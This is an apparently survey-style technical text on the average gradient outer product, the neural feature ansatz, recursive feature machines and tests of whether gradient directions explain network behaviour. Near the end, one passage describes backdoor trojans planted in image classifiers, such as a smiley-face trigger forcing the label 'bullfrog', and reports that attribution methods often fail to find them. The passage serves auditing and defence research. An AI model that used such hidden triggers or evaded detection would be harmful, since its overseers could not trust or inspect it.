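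Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, offered an explanation that starts from the same factorisation as for multi-index functions. Let z = Wh be the layer's pre-activation, its output before the nonlinear function. Since the network's output depends on h only through z, the AGOP is

G = WᵀKW,

where K is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to z. (These gradients are the pre-activation tangents, and K is their covariance, without subtracting the mean.) The neural feature matrix is WᵀW, so the ansatz would hold exactly if K were the identity matrix.

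K can be far from the identity in trained networks. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a sum of products of neighbouring inputs, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ and so on around a ring of five. The standard deviation of K's eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean, yet the cosine similarity between WᵀW and WᵀKW was 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. So the match depends on W and K being large along the same pre-activation directions.

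Gradient descent tends to arrange this. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is a number times (∇_z f)hᵀ. Each step therefore changes W along the vectors ∇_z f, and K is built from those same vectors. Let W̄ be the total change in the weights since the start. Early in training, W̄ᵀW̄ and W̄ᵀKW̄ grow in proportion to

XᵀRΘRX and XᵀRΘ²RX,

where X holds the layer's inputs, R is a diagonal matrix of loss derivatives, and Θ is the table of dot products between the vectors ∇_z f for every pair of training examples. The two expressions differ by one power of Θ. Since Θ and Θ² have the same eigenvectors, the results are often similar.

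Beaglehole and colleagues proved that the correlation between these two expressions tends to 1 for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. The theorem applies only to the very start of training. The early correlation also depends on the data, and they constructed datasets on which it is low.

On this account, the starting weights matter because they are random, so there is no reason to expect them to line up with K. If training moves the weights far enough, the change W̄ dominates and the full weight matrix becomes aligned. In convolutional networks and a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare, the changes in the weights did match the gradient directions more closely than the full weights did.

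The researchers also tested the supposed cause by rescaling each layer's gradient to a fixed length, large for the first layer and small for the others, so that the first layer had to move far from its start. On the ring task, the match was then close to perfect at every starting scale they tried, whereas ordinary training from large weights left the neural feature matrix close to the identity. This is better evidence than the correlations alone, because changing the supposed cause changed the match.

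### Linear networks match a power of the AGOP

Even when the directions agree, the strengths may not. The clearest case is a deep linear network, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, which has L weight matrices and no nonlinear functions between them. With two layers, the AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. Adjacent layers are balanced if W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, so that the second layer amplifies most where the first layer's output is largest. Substituting this gives G = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)². Each further balanced layer raises the power by one, so for L layers

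W₁ᵀW₁ = G^(1/L).

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for networks of every depth, assuming gradient descent with very small steps. Layers that start balanced stay balanced during such training. If they start unbalanced, weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights, removes the imbalance exponentially fast.

One experiment used five linear layers with a single ReLU layer on top, trained with weight decay from an unbalanced start. After training, the cosine similarity between the first layer's neural feature matrix and the AGOP of the linear part, raised to the power 1/5, was 1.000. It was 0.915 before training, when the weights were random, so a cosine similarity around 0.9 is weak evidence unless we know the starting value.

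The power affects what we can learn from the weights. Suppose a balanced five-layer network stretches one direction 32-fold, twofold at each layer, and leaves another unchanged. The AGOP's eigenvalues are 1,024 and 1, but those of the first layer's neural feature matrix are only 4 and 1. The first layer's weights rank the two directions correctly, but the difference between them is much smaller than in the AGOP.

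### A ReLU network that no power fits

For nonlinear networks, a suitable power may not exist. Tansley and colleagues consider the function max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), with inputs equally likely to fall in each quadrant. Two ReLU units compute it exactly, one with input x₁ and the other with input x₂, so the neural feature matrix is the identity. Each unit is active half the time and both are active a quarter of the time, so the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. Its eigenvalues are 3/4 along (1, 1)/√2 and 1/4 along (1, −1)/√2. Because these eigenvalues differ, no positive power of the AGOP is a multiple of the identity.

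The discrepancy grows with the number of inputs. With 100 independent inputs and 100 such units, the AGOP's leading eigenvalue is 25.25 and the other 99 are 0.25, while the neural feature matrix is still the identity, which has no leading direction. The cosine similarity is about 0.2, but the Pearson correlation is exactly 1 because the matrices differ only by a scale factor and a constant added to every entry. A high Pearson correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the leading directions agree, so the eigenvector comparison in the 2022 experiments is also needed.

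Subtracting the mean gradient before taking outer products would restore the match in this example, but it would also reduce the AGOP of any linear function to zero.

The neural feature matrix can change while the function stays the same. Tansley and colleagues add a third unit that reads x₁ + x₂ but has an outgoing weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output. The neural feature matrix becomes exactly four times the AGOP, and the ansatz now holds. Alternatively, multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 preserves the function and the AGOP, but gives the neural feature matrix eigenvalues of 100 and 1, with x₁ as its leading direction. The ansatz therefore doesn't follow from the function, and can hold only as a fact about which weights training tends to produce.

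### What the weights equal when training ends

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an equation for the neural feature matrix that holds exactly once training with weight decay has converged. At that point the pull of weight decay cancels the push of the data:

λW + (1/n) Σₖ gₖhₖᵀ = 0,

where λ is the strength of weight decay, hₖ is the layer's input for example k, and gₖ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the pre-activation. Multiply from the left by Wᵀ. Since Wᵀgₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to hₖ, written ∇ₕℓₖ, rearranging gives

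WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σₖ (∇ₕℓₖ) hₖᵀ.

The right-hand side of the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT) has no exponent to choose and multiplies each loss gradient by the layer's input, whereas the AGOP multiplies each output gradient by itself.

In five-layer ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, this matrix generally matched the weights at convergence better than the AGOP did. The equation follows algebraically from convergence, so the agreement mainly confirms that training had converged. On the photographs, the correlation stayed low for most of training and rose sharply near the end. FACT therefore describes trained networks but doesn't explain much about how features develop. It also requires λ to be positive.

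The theorem helps explain why the ansatz often works. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the two matrices for a class of kernel methods, which make predictions from similarities between data points. Both matrices are sums over pairs of training points. They differ only in how they weight each pair, and both give more weight to pairs whose points are more similar. On a modular arithmetic task, the two weightings were nearly proportional.

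They can also come apart, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a dataset to show it. The target is

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

Nearly every input is the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). About one in 100,000 instead has each coordinate drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their weighted sums, so it can represent the target exactly.

The gradient of the target is (0.02x₂, 0.02x₁, x₄, x₃), which equals (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0) at the common point. Its outer product there has entries of 0.0004 for x₁ and x₂ and zeros for x₃ and x₄. At the rare inputs, the squared derivatives with respect to x₃ and x₄ each average 5/3, which is thousands of times larger, but these inputs are so rare that they add only about 0.000017 to each variable's average in the AGOP. The AGOP is therefore dominated by x₁ and x₂.

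The weights, by contrast, are mostly on x₃ and x₄, because the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times that of x₁x₂ and takes larger weights to produce. The product x₃x₄ is zero at the common point, so getting this term wrong raises the loss only on the rare inputs. But weight decay is weak enough that fitting those inputs still lowers the total loss.

After a million training steps, the cosine similarity between the neural feature matrix and the AGOP was below 0.068, while its similarity with the FACT matrix was 0.994. Raising the AGOP to a different power doesn't fix this mismatch. Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that for any power and any threshold above zero, there is a version of this dataset for which the best-fitting network's similarity is below that threshold.

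Ordinary data are rarely as lopsided as this contrived dataset. Still, an auditor may well face a model that behaves one way on nearly all inputs and responds strongly to something else on a few. In this example, the weights clearly show the rare response, but averaging over the data almost removes it from the AGOP.

### Aligned responses with scattered weights

The weights can also be less informative than the gradient directions. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks to match a target that depends on only a few directions out of 100, which span the task subspace. Kumar used a version of Muon, an optimiser that rescales each update to be equally large in every direction that the gradient spans.

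Late in training, 83 to 90 per cent of the mean squared gradient (the AGOP's eigenvalue mass) lay in the task subspace, compared with only 29 to 50 per cent of the squared weights. The two shares would be equal if the neural feature matrix were proportional to the AGOP.

Kumar did not test other powers, and one of them might explain much of the gap. Suppose 87 per cent of the AGOP's mass is spread evenly over 8 task directions and the rest evenly over 42 others. Taking the square root of each eigenvalue reduces the task directions' share to 53 per cent. So the measurement rules out the original ansatz for these networks, but not the looser version.

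Weights outside the task subspace can have little effect on the output if the units' contributions cancel. In the four-unit network that computes x₁ from (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2, half the weight mass is on x₂, but its contributions cancel exactly, so it has no effect on the output. Muon's equal-sized updates may encourage such weights, since most of each update falls outside the task subspace when that subspace is small, though Kumar notes that this doesn't by itself explain the measured shares. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay, and found that the first layer's weights did recover the target's low-dimensional structure, more accurately with more data. Whether the weights match the task subspace probably depends a good deal on the training recipe.

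Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, drops the requirement on strengths altogether and asks only whether the two matrices share eigenvectors. They do exactly when the order of multiplication makes no difference, so the mismatch is GWᵀW − WᵀWG. Substituting G = WᵀKW gives

GWᵀW − WᵀWG = Wᵀ(KWWᵀ − WWᵀK)W.

The bracket measures the disagreement between K and the weights on the layer's output side. Multiplying by W on both sides shrinks any part of this disagreement that involves directions the layer barely amplifies. The two matrices can therefore look well aligned at the layer's input even when the bracket contains a considerable mismatch. In Nyström's experiments with deeper networks, several sources of mismatch were large but mostly cancelled one another. Nyström concludes that alignment varies with the layer and the scale of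 the weights, and that training does not always produce it.

### What an auditor can infer

One inference from weights to gradients is always safe in a fully connected network. Because G = WᵀKW, the mean squared response along a direction v satisfies

vᵀGv ≤ κ‖Wv‖²,

where κ is the largest eigenvalue of K. If a layer's weights remove a direction completely, the output cannot respond to it on any input, including inputs that the auditor has never tried. In the other direction, if the output responds to v, the layer's weights must pass v on.

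Large weights along a direction are weaker evidence than large gradients that the network has learned to use it. The weights may be left over from random initialization, belong to units whose effects cancel or that have no outgoing weight, or produce a response only on inputs missing from the dataset. An auditor who finds a direction with large weights and small gradients can test the last possibility by looking for inputs that vary along that direction. Finding such directions seems a better use of the neural feature matrix than substituting it for the AGOP, which an auditor with access to the weights can compute anyway.

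An auditor who can only query a model might try to estimate its first-layer weights from its gradients. The evidence best supports this for networks whose weights started small and moved far from their initial values. Even for these networks, the auditor should expect to recover the main directions but be less confident about their relative strengths.

Even a perfect match between the gradient directions and the neural feature matrix WᵀW would not determine what the layer computes. Applying any rotation Q to the layer's outputs leaves the matrix unchanged, since (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW, but changes what the individual units compute. The matrix shows which input directions the layer amplifies, but not which units respond to them or how later layers combine the results.

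In a transformer, the bound above does not apply to the AGOP of the residual stream as a whole. Many weight matrices read from the stream, and its contents also pass directly to later layers, so a direction that one matrix removes can still reach the output by another route.

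## Can a model built from the directions alone reproduce the behaviour?

If a network's gradient directions capture what it has learned, another model given those directions should be able to reproduce the network's behaviour. Most tests use the recursive feature machine (RFM), a model without layers that gets its directions from its own gradients. On clean data, the RFM often matches or beats trained networks, and it shares some of their oddities, such as a sudden late jump in test accuracy. It falls well behind them when some of the training labels are wrong. Even when their scores match, the RFM and a network can respond differently to the same input.

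The RFM also gets the training data and the correct labels, so some of its success does not come from the directions. The natural control is to train the same learner without the directions.

### The recursive feature machine

Kernel regression predicts from similarity to the n training examples:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x⁽¹⁾) + … + αₙK(x, x⁽ⁿ⁾).

The kernel K is a formula that gives larger values for more similar inputs. Fitting the model means solving a set of linear equations for the coefficients α. An ordinary kernel is fixed in advance, so it can't learn that some directions matter more than others. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the kernel an adjustable matrix M, which weights the directions when it measures distance:

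K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))),

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The algorithm is:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally.
2. Fit the coefficients α using K_M.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted f over the training inputs.
4. Replace M with this AGOP and return to step 2.

Changing M has the same effect as multiplying every input by M^(1/2) and keeping the original kernel. Some versions first raise the AGOP to a power, usually 1/2. The inputs can be any vectors, and researchers have also used the algorithm to monitor and steer language models, as *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) notes.

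A case with four training points shows why the loop strengthens useful directions. Put the points at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and label each with its first coordinate, so that x₂ is irrelevant. Use the Gaussian kernel exp(−½(x − z)ᵀM(x − z)). By symmetry M stays diagonal, with weights m₁ and m₂. The slopes of the fitted function at the training points then have sizes

2m₁q₁/(1 − q₁) along x₁ and 2m₂q₂/(1 + q₂) along x₂, where qᵢ = e^(−2mᵢ),

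and the squares of these slopes are the next weights. The last column gives the prediction at a new point, (1, 3), where the right answer is 1.

| Fit | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Prediction at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| Third | 0.82 | 0.0029 | 0.99 |
| Fourth | 0.16 | 0.000008 | 1.00 |

The first fit has to rise from −1 to 1 along x₁. It is a little flatter along x₂, where it connects points with equal labels. Reweighting brings the points closer together along x₂ than along x₁, which makes the next fit even flatter along x₂. Every fit matches all four labels exactly, so the training error stays at zero and doesn't reflect this progress.

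*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) points out that the loop can only strengthen a direction that the fitted predictor already responds to. If a direction's weight reaches zero, the predictor stops depending on that direction, so the weight stays at zero. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to M.

The loop also learns shortcuts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an RFM on 500 planes and only 53 trucks, again with a planted star that revealed the class. It fitted the training pictures perfectly from the start, but its accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 55.8 to 100 per cent as M concentrated on the star. The test accuracy of a network trained on the same pictures rose from about 80 to 99.4 per cent after it had nearly fitted them. On 12 face-classification tasks, the top eigenvectors of the RFM's matrix and a network's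 first-layer neural feature matrix had a correlation above 0.99.

Accuracy is harder to interpret. Across 121 tabular datasets, the RFM averaged 85.4 per cent, the same kernel without reweighting 83.8 and neural networks 79.4. The learned directions therefore added less than two points, and the kernel alone was more accurate than the networks. The RFM's six-point lead over the networks makes it a better predictor, but it also means that their predictions differ on at least 6 per cent of test examples on average.

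### Modular arithmetic without a network

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, so 40 + 30 modulo 61 is 9. A network trained on some of the possible sums can fit them perfectly but do no better than chance on the rest for a long time, then quickly become almost perfect on those too. Researchers call this grokking. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) produced it in a simple two-layer network with plain gradient descent, and derived explicit formulas for weights that solve the task.

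Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, asked whether grokking requires a neural network. They trained RFMs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Each input was a list of 122 zeros and ones, with a single one in the first half marking the number a and another in the second half marking b. The training loss was zero at every iteration. Test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed for about the first eight iterations, then accuracy rose sharply to 100 per cent. Only M changes between iterations, so the improvement must come from the reweighting. Explanations of grokking that depend on gradient descent or on the size of a network's weights can't explain this result.

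For addition and subtraction, the block of the final matrix that relates a to b is clearly circulant, meaning that each row repeats the previous one shifted one place to the right, as in (5, 2, 7), (7, 5, 2), (2, 7, 5), or to the left. This suits the task because raising a by one and lowering b by one leaves their sum unchanged. For multiplication and division, the pattern appears only after each number is written as a power of 2 modulo 61 and the rows and columns are sorted by exponent, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents. An auditor who didn't think to reorder the matrix could have the right one and miss the pattern.

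The pattern develops gradually while the test loss is still flat. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the block was from circulant and found that this distance shrank nearly linearly over the first ten iterations. They also found that the current AGOP grew steadily more similar to the final one. But the first measure requires knowing what pattern to look for, and the second requires the finished model, so an observer could not have used either to predict the drop in test loss.

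A function of four weighted sums of the inputs could solve the task, but the RFM and the networks both learned matrices with many sizeable eigenvalues, so there is no short list of leading directions. The reconstruction succeeds with the full matrix, which is less compact than the kind of summary that makes gradient directions attractive.

The networks in the study had one hidden layer with squared activations. Their neural feature matrices had the same kind of striped, circulant blocks as the RFMs' matrices, which is the evidence that networks and RFMs learn alike. Each network's neural feature matrix also had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the square root of its own AGOP, but this does not compare the network with an RFM.

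Mallinar and colleagues then built circulant blocks from random numbers and used them to transform the inputs. An ordinary kernel machine, with no reweighting loop, learned the tasks from the transformed inputs better than the RFM did. Networks also benefited. With 17.5 per cent of the pairs for training, they reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred epochs (passes through the data), whereas networks trained on the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000. This is good evidence that circulant structure helps both kinds of learner. It also makes the reconstruction a weaker test of any one network, because if almost any circulant matrix works, a successful reconstruction can't show that the directions are that network's own.

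Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices carries out the Fourier multiplication algorithm for subtraction. Earlier researchers had proposed this algorithm as the networks' method. It turns each number into a set of waves and multiplies the waves frequency by frequency, so that their phases add. But the proof uses a separate, hand-chosen matrix for each output and training on every possible pair, while an RFM learns a single matrix from some of the pairs. The theorem makes it plausible that the RFM computes its answers this way, but does not prove it for the RFM or for networks.

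### Predicting which answers will be wrong

A more demanding test is to predict a model's mistakes. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) did this for RFMs in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*. They trained an RFM on every sum modulo 61 except the doubles, a + a, and tested it on those. Although it had been trained on 98 per cent of all pairs, its accuracy was zero. When they moved one random training pair into the test set, accuracy rose to 98 per cent.

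The explanation is a symmetry. Without the doubles, every training pair (a, b) has a mirror image (b, a) with the same answer, and the RFM learns only that swapping the numbers changes nothing. This is no help with a double, which is its own mirror image. Removing one pair leaves another without its partner, and the RFM then finds the wider pattern. (This was with a Gaussian kernel. With a quadratic kernel, moving 200 pairs brought accuracy only to 91 per cent.)

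Tomàs and colleagues next started an RFM from a matrix that encoded only the swap, and trained it on a random half of the pairs modulo 29. They predicted that it would get a new pair right exactly when the pair's mirror image was in the training set, and this held for every test pair. This is stronger evidence about what the matrix had captured than an accuracy score could have given. Researchers could train and test networks on the same splits. If networks learn as RFMs do, they should also fail on the doubles.

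### Where the reconstruction falls behind

On clean modular arithmetic, networks and RFMs both get perfect scores. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis, Gil Pasternak corrupted some of the training labels to see whether they would still agree. Networks kept their test accuracy above 80 per cent with up to 32 per cent of the labels wrong. The RFM's accuracy fell sharply, and at the highest noise level it was 68 points below the networks'.

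Pasternak fitted an ordinary kernel machine to the first-layer outputs of a network trained with 16 per cent of the labels wrong. The kernel machine was almost perfect at every noise level and beat the network itself. Random circulant features also helped a great deal. So the RFM's problem is in how it learns its directions, not in its kernel, probably because it fits the wrong labels almost exactly and its gradients then reflect them. However, the first-layer experiment doesn't isolate the directions, because a layer's outputs also depend on its nonlinear function.

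Other changes to the data also widened the gap. Sampling the pairs with replacement made the RFM perform much worse, even when every pair was equally likely. Further runs showed that most of the damage came from having fewer distinct pairs, which hurt the networks less.

Pasternak's modified method, the K-Inverse-RFM, changes the targets of the fit, usually from the labels y to K⁻¹y, where K holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples. These targets are the coefficients that ordinary kernel regression would use. Pasternak suggests that this lets the model share what it learns across classes, whereas ordinary kernel regression fits each class separately. The method also averages the AGOP over several iterations and uses a stronger ridge penalty, which makes the model less likely to fit every label exactly.

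Under label noise, the modification closed 64 per cent of the gap to the networks on average, and matched them until about 14 per cent of the labels were wrong. It made all three changes at once, so it's unclear how much the new targets contributed. The ridge penalty was a thousand times larger than the standard RFM's, and a larger penalty is itself a common remedy for noisy labels. When Pasternak encoded each number by its remainders after division by three smaller numbers, the modified method beat the networks in five of six comparisons, so its behaviour again differed from theirs, though favourably.

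These failures show that a kernel's gradients are an unreliable substitute for the network's when data are noisy or scarce. They don't show that the network's own AGOP is a poor summary of it, because the RFM doesn't use the network's gradients.

### Classes that collapse into clusters

Reconstruction can also target what happens inside a network. Late in training, a deep classifier's internal vectors for examples of the same class tend to shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles, a pattern called neural collapse. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, reproduced it with a Deep RFM, which stacks the procedure in layers. Each layer fits a kernel machine to its inputs, multiplies those inputs by the square root of the machine's AGOP, and passes the result through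 an untrained random nonlinear function.

After 18 such layers, the vectors for handwritten digits and for small photographs had almost completely collapsed. Only the AGOP step pulled the examples in each class together, while the random function pushed examples slightly apart.

A linear predictor shows how this can happen. Suppose f(x) = βᵀx fits the training labels exactly, so that βᵀx = y for every example. Its AGOP is ββᵀ, and multiplying an input by it gives

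ββᵀx = βy.

The result depends on x only through its label, so one step maps all the examples of a class to the same point. Beaglehole and colleagues proved that, with kernels close enough to linear, the examples approach this arrangement at an exponential rate over the layers, up to a small error, when the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples.

For trained networks, the evidence is less direct. The researchers split each layer's weight matrix into a part that stretches the inputs and determines WᵀW, and a rotation applied afterwards. In several kinds of image network trained from small starting weights, the stretching reduced the spread within classes more than the rotation and nonlinear function did. The link to gradients relies on the neural feature ansatz, and the correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP averaged about 0.74 in the two networks whose results they highlight.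 The equal spacing of the classes was strong only in the last layer.

Collapse also appears in the unconstrained features model, a theoretical model that leaves out the training data and most of the network. Since such different models produce the same clusters, the clusters alone are weak evidence for how a particular network forms them.

### What a closer comparison would need

If a model built from the directions alone matches the network's accuracy, the directions are sufficient for some learner to reach that accuracy. The match doesn't show that the network uses the directions in the same way, or even that the two models give the same answers. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time may agree on every input or disagree on as many as a fifth of them.

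Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found a difference between models that accuracy does not measure. They took 388 pictures of clothing that all their models classified correctly, and estimated the smallest change to the pixels that would alter each model's answer. For most pictures, a kernel machine with a fixed kernel withstood a larger change than a fully connected network did. The RFM's results overlapped with those of the fixed kernel. On this measure, the RFM behaved like the kernel inside it rather than the network, even though it had learned its own directions.

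In a closer comparison, the experimenter would compute the AGOP from the network's gradients, keep the leading directions, and train a second model to predict the network's outputs from each input's position along them. The targets should be the network's outputs, including the wrong ones, because a model trained on the correct labels can score well for reasons unrelated to the network. The experimenter should also train the same learner on random directions and on the principal components of the data, to test whether the gradient directions predict the network's outputs any better.

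The test should then compare the two models' answers on each held-out input, counting matches separately for the inputs that the network gets wrong. Shared mistakes are especially informative when there are many classes. With 61 possible answers, two models that make independent, random mistakes on the same input would choose the same wrong answer only one time in 60. Another network, trained from different random weights, is a useful baseline, since even two training runs of the same network disagree on some inputs.

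Clean modular arithmetic is a poor test of whether a model built from the directions reproduces the original's behaviour, because models that have learned the task get all 3,721 sums right and leave no errors to compare. Partly trained models or noisy labels would provide errors. Inputs that aren't valid sums, such as lists with fractions in place of the zeros and ones, would also allow a comparison, because infinitely many functions agree on every valid sum but differ on these inputs.

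## How are input directions checked against a network's behaviour?

Rebuilding a network's behaviour in another model tests its directions indirectly. More direct tests change the inputs to the original network, or retrain it on changed inputs, and measure the effect. Changing inputs along leading gradient directions alters predictions far more often than changing them along random directions. Gradient maps have also revealed a shortcut that a removal test then confirmed. But explanations based on the AGOP have not consistently outperformed older methods, and no method was clearly best on real tabular data.

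### Moving inputs along a direction

The simplest test is to add a multiple of a direction to many inputs and measure how the output changes. For a small step of size δ along an eigenvector of the average gradient outer product (AGOP), the mean squared change is about δ²λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. A small-step test on the inputs used to compute the AGOP therefore only confirms that the eigenvalue was calculated correctly. The test becomes informative when it uses larger steps or new inputs, or when it measures changes in the network's decision rather than just a score.

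The basic control is a random direction of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will alter some predictions. For small steps, the mean squared response to a random direction is on average the mean of all the eigenvalues. If the leading eigenvalue for a 784-pixel picture is half their sum, the leading direction's mean squared response is 392 times the average for random directions. Even a mediocre direction could easily beat random ones, so harder controls are useful too, such as the first principal component of the data or the difference between two classes' average pictures.

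Cui and colleagues derived a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, from the leading directions of a classifier's loss. They added it to every picture in a test set and counted how many predictions changed. The table compares their perturbation with one from an earlier method and with a random pattern, all of the same length.

| Test pictures | Gradient-based pattern | Earlier method | Random pattern |
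|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 classes | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |

In the 100-class case, a random pattern changes more than half of the predictions (last column). Without that comparison, the 100-class result would look like the strongest of the three.

If moving an input along a direction changes the output, the network responds to steps of that size, but it may not rely on the direction for ordinary inputs, which may hardly vary along it. A step can also leave the output unchanged even though the function depends on the direction. For example, with the function (x₁ + x₂)², a step along the leading direction that takes x₁ + x₂ from 2 to −2 leaves the output at 4. Trying several step sizes, forwards and backwards, guards against this.

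### Removing a direction, or keeping only it

To remove a direction w, set every input's position along it to the dataset's average, μ:

x → x − (w·(x − μ))w.

To keep only w, do the reverse and set everything else to the average:

x → μ + (w·(x − μ))w.

If removing a direction w from the inputs changes the output much more than removing a comparable random direction does, the network relies on w for those inputs. If keeping only w preserves the output, w is sufficient for them. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. When an input contains two cues and the network needs only one of them, removing either cue leaves the answer unchanged, even though each is sufficient alone. If the network needs both, removing either changes the answer, but neither is sufficient alone. So a direction that fails the removal test may still matter, because the network may have a substitute for it.

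To check their finding that a lipstick detector relied on the eyes, Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced parts of the faces it was shown. The network, trained on 40,000 photographs of faces, was right on 90.8 per cent of test photographs. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. Replacing the eyes, using the AGOP's diagonal to choose the pixels, lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. The lip replacement also serves as a rough control, since it disturbs the picture too. Replacing a random patch the size of the eye region would be a better control.

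They also ran a version of the keep-only test on several face tasks. They kept only the 2 per cent of pixels with the largest diagonal entries in the first layer's neural feature matrix, blanked out the rest, and trained new networks on the resulting images. Accuracy rose in many cases, so those pixels contain enough information for the task. This doesn't show that the original networks ignored the other 98 per cent, because the test used newly trained networks.

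Cui and colleagues kept only 50 directions out of 16,384 at the seventh layer of an image classifier and replaced all the later layers with a quadratic function of the positions along those 50. Before any retraining, accuracy fell by 0.6 points from 93.3 per cent. Cutting the network at the fifth layer instead lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

Both tests can produce inputs unlike any real ones. A photograph reduced to a single direction is nearly the average photograph, so the network's output on it may not be a good guide to its output on real photographs.

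### Comparing with a planted answer

Nobody knows the correct list of directions for an ordinary network, so researchers plant a feature in the training data, such as the gold and black stars on pictures of trucks and planes, and check whether the method finds it. In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 pictures that each joined a photograph to a handwritten digit, either of which was enough to identify the class. The diagonal of the first layer's neural feature matrix was bright mainly on the digit, and its correlation of 0.85 with the AGOP indicated that changing the digit's pixels would affect the output most. The network apparently relied mainly on the digit, which was the simpler cue.

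When testers plant a known direction in the training data to check a method, they also have to check that the network learned it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, trained convolutional networks on data in which a single direction separated the classes. Many of the networks found some directions surprisingly hard to learn. If a method misses a planted direction, the network may have missed it too. Removing that direction from test inputs would show whether the network's predictions depend on it.

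Another test is to plant a feature that is irrelevant to the task, which a summary of what the network responds to should leave out. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) gave pictures of clothing one of ten colours and varied how closely the colour matched the label. A simple classifier could read the colour from the network's activations even when the colours were random and useless for the task. It could read the colour from vectors based on the network's Jacobian only to the extent that colour helped with the task. These vectors are not AGOP directions, but the result supports the general idea that derivatives leave out information that a network carries but does not use.

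The results were worse in a harder test by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted trojans, hidden rules that link a trigger to a wrong answer, in networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A smiley face anywhere in a picture made one network classify it as "bullfrog" 96 per cent of the time. They then ran 16 attribution methods, which score each pixel's importance to a prediction, on 100 pictures that contained a trigger patch, and compared each map with the patch's true position. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers part of the picture and measures the change in output, beat it consistently.

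The 16 methods did not include the AGOP, though several of them use gradients. The methods also received pictures containing the trigger, which an auditor may not have. Casper and colleagues point out that a method that analyses a dataset can't expose a trigger missing from it.

### Attribution benchmarks for the AGOP

Two studies from 2026 turned the AGOP into an attribution method and compared it with established ones, including Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's difference from a baseline by the average derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

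Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested two kinds of map for image classifiers. One is the AGOP's diagonal, which is the same for every picture. The other multiplies each picture's own gradient by the square root of that diagonal, which gives more weight to pixels that matter across the training set. In the main tests, a four-pixel shape in an 8 by 8 picture determined the class, so the correct pixels were known exactly. The table gives the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. The last row comes from a larger network that classified realistic scenes by whether metal or rubber objects dominated.

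| Task | Random map | Integrated Gradients | Weighted gradient | Diagonal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape adds brightness | 0.059 | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.235 |
| Shape multiplies brightness | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| Shape moves and turns | 0.061 | 0.540 | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Realistic scenes | 0.130 | 0.109 | 0.129 | 0.149 |

When the shape stayed in place, the weighted gradient improved on Integrated Gradients by 44 per cent in the first row, and the diagonal improved on it sevenfold in the second. When the shape moved about, the diagonal spread over all the shape's possible positions and did little better than chance, while Integrated Gradients followed the shape in each picture. In another task, where the class depended on an exclusive-or (XOR) of pixel values, no method's overlap score rose above 0.01.

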